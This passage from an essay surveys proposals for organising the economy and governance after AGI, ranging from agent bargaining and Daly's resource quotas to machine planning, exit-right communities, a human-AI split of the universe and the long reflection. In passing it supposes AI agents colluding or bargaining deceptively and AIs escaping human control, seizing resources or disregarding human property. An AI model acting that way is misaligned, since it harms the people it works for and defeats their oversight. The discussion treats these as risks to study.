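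Tests of agent bargaining are still small. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which agents help people at an event arrange dinners and negotiate community decisions. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, expects agents to negotiate for people and check that others keep their agreements. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, agents with different owners may free-ride, collude or bargain deceptively, and better reasoning does not necessarily prevent this.

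### Limits on growth

Krier's agents would put a price on pollution without limiting the total, whereas post-growth economists would set the limit first. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), Herman Daly proposed that governments auction a fixed quota of each natural resource, set a minimum income, cap income and wealth, and issue tradable licences to have children. Markets, firms and private property would continue within these limits.

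Daly wrote about people on a crowded planet, but rapid growth after a singularity would make physical limits more urgent. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in a little under 400 years, and the waste heat would have made the planet uninhabitable well before then. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than thirteen years. Some version of Daly's quota would then be necessary for human survival, unless most of the growth happened in space. Licences could also apply to copies of minds, so that nobody could make a basic income unaffordable by creating a million copies to claim it.

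The selection argument applies here too, because a country that limits itself will fall behind one that doesn't. Supporters can reply that countries could agree on the limits, but those countries would need enough power to enforce the agreement everywhere. Supporters can also point out that a limit on energy need not stop improvements in medicine or art.

### Planning by machine

Daly would let markets divide up a fixed total, but a planner could also do this. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that rational planning was impossible without private ownership of the means of production. If nobody buys and sells steel mills or machines, they have no prices, so a planner can't tell whether to build a tunnel that saves labour but uses more steel.

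Mathematics provides a partial answer. Suppose a planner has 100 hours of robot time and 60 bars of steel:

- A bed takes two hours and one bar, and people value it at 5.
- A bicycle takes one hour and one bar, and people value it at 3.

The best plan is to make 40 beds and 20 bicycles, which are worth 260 in total. The calculation also shows that another hour of robot time would add 2 to that total and another bar of steel would add 1. The planner can use these last two numbers like prices, although nobody has traded anything.

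In 1967 the socialist economist Oskar Lange wrote that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second. Planning a whole economy is much harder. Under one standard bound, planning for ten times as many goods requires roughly 3,000 times as much computing, though the problem is easier when each good needs only a few inputs.

However, computing power does not reveal that people value beds at 5 and bicycles at 3. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that such knowledge is spread among millions of people, and much of it is about particular times and places. Krier uses this argument against central planners. But if your agent can learn that you tolerate loud music on Saturdays and not on Sundays, and can send that information to millions of other agents, it could send it to a planner too. The technology Krier relies on would therefore weaken one of the best arguments against planning.

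Some of Hayek's case against central planning would hold even if planners had more powerful computers. People often discover what they want only when they see what is on offer, and many inventions come from someone trying an idea that experts had rejected. More powerful computers would also make the economy more complicated, since it would be full of AIs making their own plans. A planner could let some AIs compete and experiment, but this would bring back part of the market.

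Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity to get easier targets. Honest AI managers would remove that problem, but planning would still concentrate power, because whoever controlled the planner would control everyone's livelihood. Several planners could check one another, though they would then need a way to trade or settle disputes.

### Rewards chosen by AIs

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefly suggested a mixture of market and planning. AI systems would run a capitalist economy among themselves and give people resources for whatever the AIs thought made sense to reward, using judgment ultimately derived from human values. Amodei presented this as one of several possibilities and said they all had many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation.

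An AI might reward a man for looking after his neighbour or learning the cello, although a machine could do either better. Unlike a basic income, this would give people something to work for, but they would soon learn what the AI was measuring. If it counted visits to lonely neighbours, people would make more visits, including unwelcome ones. An AI that was good at judging people could catch many of these tricks, but only by watching people closely.

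People would also have no obvious way to appeal the AI's judgment. A worker who dislikes one employer can look for another, and a Renaissance painter rejected by one court could try the next. Amodei's suggestion would be safer with many AI patrons that rewarded different things, and with a guaranteed minimum for anyone whom none of them rewarded.

### Communities with a right to leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals on the EA Forum, describes one group of proposals in which many communities would live by their own rules and anyone could leave. Two sisters could reasonably disagree, one preferring Daly's limits and the other Krier's markets, and each could live as she chose. No person or AI could impose its idea of a good life on everyone else, even if that idea was right.

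Someone who is allowed to leave a community may still be unable to. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A child with little schooling may find it hard to live outside the community, but forcing the community to teach her more would interfere with its way of life. AI makes the problem worse, because a community could create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly it treats them.

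Someone also has to protect the right to leave, and nobody can be free to leave the protector's authority. The survey compares this protector to the state in classical liberalism, but the protector might now have to restrain superintelligences. People could make the protector's rules hard to change without making them permanent, as they do with constitutions. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether weapons make attack easier than defence. If they do, communities may need a protector powerful enough to be dangerous. Otherwise, communities could mostly protect themselves.

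Separate communities might also fail to pay for things that everyone values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues against very fragmented government for this reason. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a pound spent on protecting wild animals at 1p, whoever spends it. Nobody would choose to give a pound alone, but if everyone has to give one, each person gets £10 worth of benefit for £1. A shared tax could collect this money, but a thousand independent communities would each prefer the others to pay. So a right of exit works better if people who leave their community still have to pay certain shared taxes.

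### A division between humans and AIs

If AIs became too powerful for people to control, people might still negotiate a guaranteed share of the universe and leave the rest to the AIs. Within that share, they could keep all six of today's arrangements or none of them. Unlike a right of exit, this would be a settlement that nobody expected to renegotiate.

The AIs would not have to give up much to provide the share. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. But that does not guarantee that the AIs would provide it. In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared expecting them to do so with expecting Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, to hand over $77 just because it was a tiny part of his fortune.

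People therefore need something to bargain with. They could refuse to release an AI until it agreed, or the AI might keep its promise so that other AIs would trust it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that the first approach would require people to read an AI's mind well enough to know that it would keep its word. If they could do that, they could probably build an AI that shared their values instead. But making an AI keep one clear promise might be easier than giving it good values in general.

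Growiec and colleagues describe what might happen without an agreement. As in Millidge's argument, people keep their property but own an ever smaller share of the economy. Inequality among people may even fall, because they are all in the part of the economy that no longer grows quickly. Then humans and AIs compete for energy, land or minerals, and the AIs may stop respecting human property.

A proposal called Stratified Utopia would divide space according to values instead of species. People who care about family life or sacred places mostly want the Earth and its surroundings, while those who want as much happiness as possible in the universe care mainly about the billions of galaxies farther away. Each group could therefore get around 99% of what it wanted. The proposal fails if someone wants everything, or if two groups want the same holy site.

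### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he published in 2004, would go further and leave the choice of institutions to an AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then:

1. Act only where most of these improved wishes strongly agreed and few strongly disagreed.
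2. Require less agreement to prevent something than to do it.
3. Stop visibly if it found too little agreement, rather than force a result.

Yudkowsky meant this as a way to start, after which people could choose something else. It could keep every present arrangement or abolish them all. Even perfect knowledge of people's wishes might not determine which arrangement to choose. Suppose Anna ranks markets first, planning second and small communes third. Ben ranks planning first, communes second and markets third, and Cara ranks communes first, markets second and planning third. Two of the three prefer markets to planning, two prefer planning to communes, and two prefer communes to markets, so whichever the AI chooses, a majority would prefer something else.

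The biggest problem is checking the answer. If an AI reports that wiser versions of us would abolish money, we can't easily tell whether it has understood us or made a mistake. Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and veto it, but the judge might reject a good result just because it looked strange. The programmers also have to decide whose wishes count, and including animals or digital minds could change the answer completely.

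A more decentralised version would give each person an AI to work out what they want and bargain with other people's AIs, so nobody would need to build one AI for all of humanity. However, such a system might not correct mistakes that nearly everyone shares. In a society that accepted slavery, for example, AIs that faithfully represented their users could have negotiated the price of slaves without questioning slavery itself.

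### Postponing the choice

If shared moral mistakes are likely, it may be better not to choose a permanent arrangement yet. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and then takes as long as it needs to decide what to do with the future. More recently, MacAskill has used the term viatopia for a society that is likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. A viatopia might have a low risk of war, widely shared power and good public debate, but it does not need an agreed final goal.

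Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of what we could reach out of range each year, so a century of reflection would put only about one fifty-millionth out of range. Waiting could do much more harm to people alive now, since about 60 million people die each year and advanced technology might save many of them. But people could develop medicine while they reflect and postpone irreversible decisions such as settling other galaxies.

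The caretaker institution in charge during the wait may be a bigger danger. Suppose people who commit now have a 50% chance of choosing well, and a century of reflection would raise this to 80%. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that the caretaker refuses to give up power or someone captures it, the chance of avoiding both for a century is about 90%. The overall chance of choosing well is then 72%. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, the overall chance is only 48%, so people would do slightly better by choosing at once. This calculation counts every such seizure of power as a failure, but it shows how safe a caretaker would have to be.

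Temporary institutions have a mixed record. Roman dictators originally served for no more than six months, but in 44 BCE Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The United Nations Trusteeship Council did better. It supervised eleven territories until they became self-governing or independent, and suspended its work in 1994 after the last one, Palau, became independent. But other countries could put pressure on the powers that ran those territories, and a caretaker for the whole world would face no such outside pressure.

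Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping everyone from acting early would require something like a world government, which might never let the reflection end. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that making the world safe probably requires big decisions about global government, AI and perhaps space, and people were supposed to reflect on those decisions before making them.

Postponement also favours the arrangements in place when it begins. If people keep their property for a century while they think, those who save most will own a much larger share by the end, and may be able to block any plan to redistribute it. A caretaker that wanted to keep the options open would have to limit this concentration of wealth, for example by taxing fortunes or giving everyone capital they can't sell. It would then be governing, and people would need a way to remove it if it governed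 badly.

### The workshops and Duvenaud's verdict

Since 2025, researchers have held workshops to look for arrangements that would be good for people and stable after AGI. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first, which Schaeffer attended on 14 July 2025. Joe Carlsmith and Morgan MacInnes gave their talks on competition there, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo spoke about how people could flourish in a very unequal world. Ngo suggested aiming for healthy relations between unequals, like those between a parent and a child. But unlike children, who eventually become their parents' equals, people might remain dependent on AIs forever.

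Afterwards Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" on which human interests are respected after AGI. To him, the best plan still seemed to be asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights held. He also wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, because this would have shown outsiders more clearly how undeveloped thinking in the area is.

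The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists speakers including Anton Korinek, Anders Sandberg and Beren Millidge. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* set out economic predictions about a post-AGI world rather than a plan for navigating it. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust emphasised how expensive a worldwide basic income would be.

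The third workshop was in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still included the questions of which good stable states people might hope to reach and how political systems could adapt once humans were no longer necessary.

Proposals from later in 2026 don't overturn Duvenaud's verdict either. Trammell and Ho leave aside how the state would raise the money, and Growiec and colleagues assume that people avoid an AI takeover. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most proposals describe an end state but skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly and people are still competing for power. It recommends developing tools that help people reason and negotiate, because nearly all the proposals would benefit from them.

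The verdict is weaker evidence that no good path exists. In 1750 hardly anyone could have described a plausible route to abolishing slavery, but most of the world had abolished it within 150 years. But abolitionists had generations to try things and recover from defeats, and enslaved people could rebel or escape. After AGI, people might have only a few years before they lost the power to change course.
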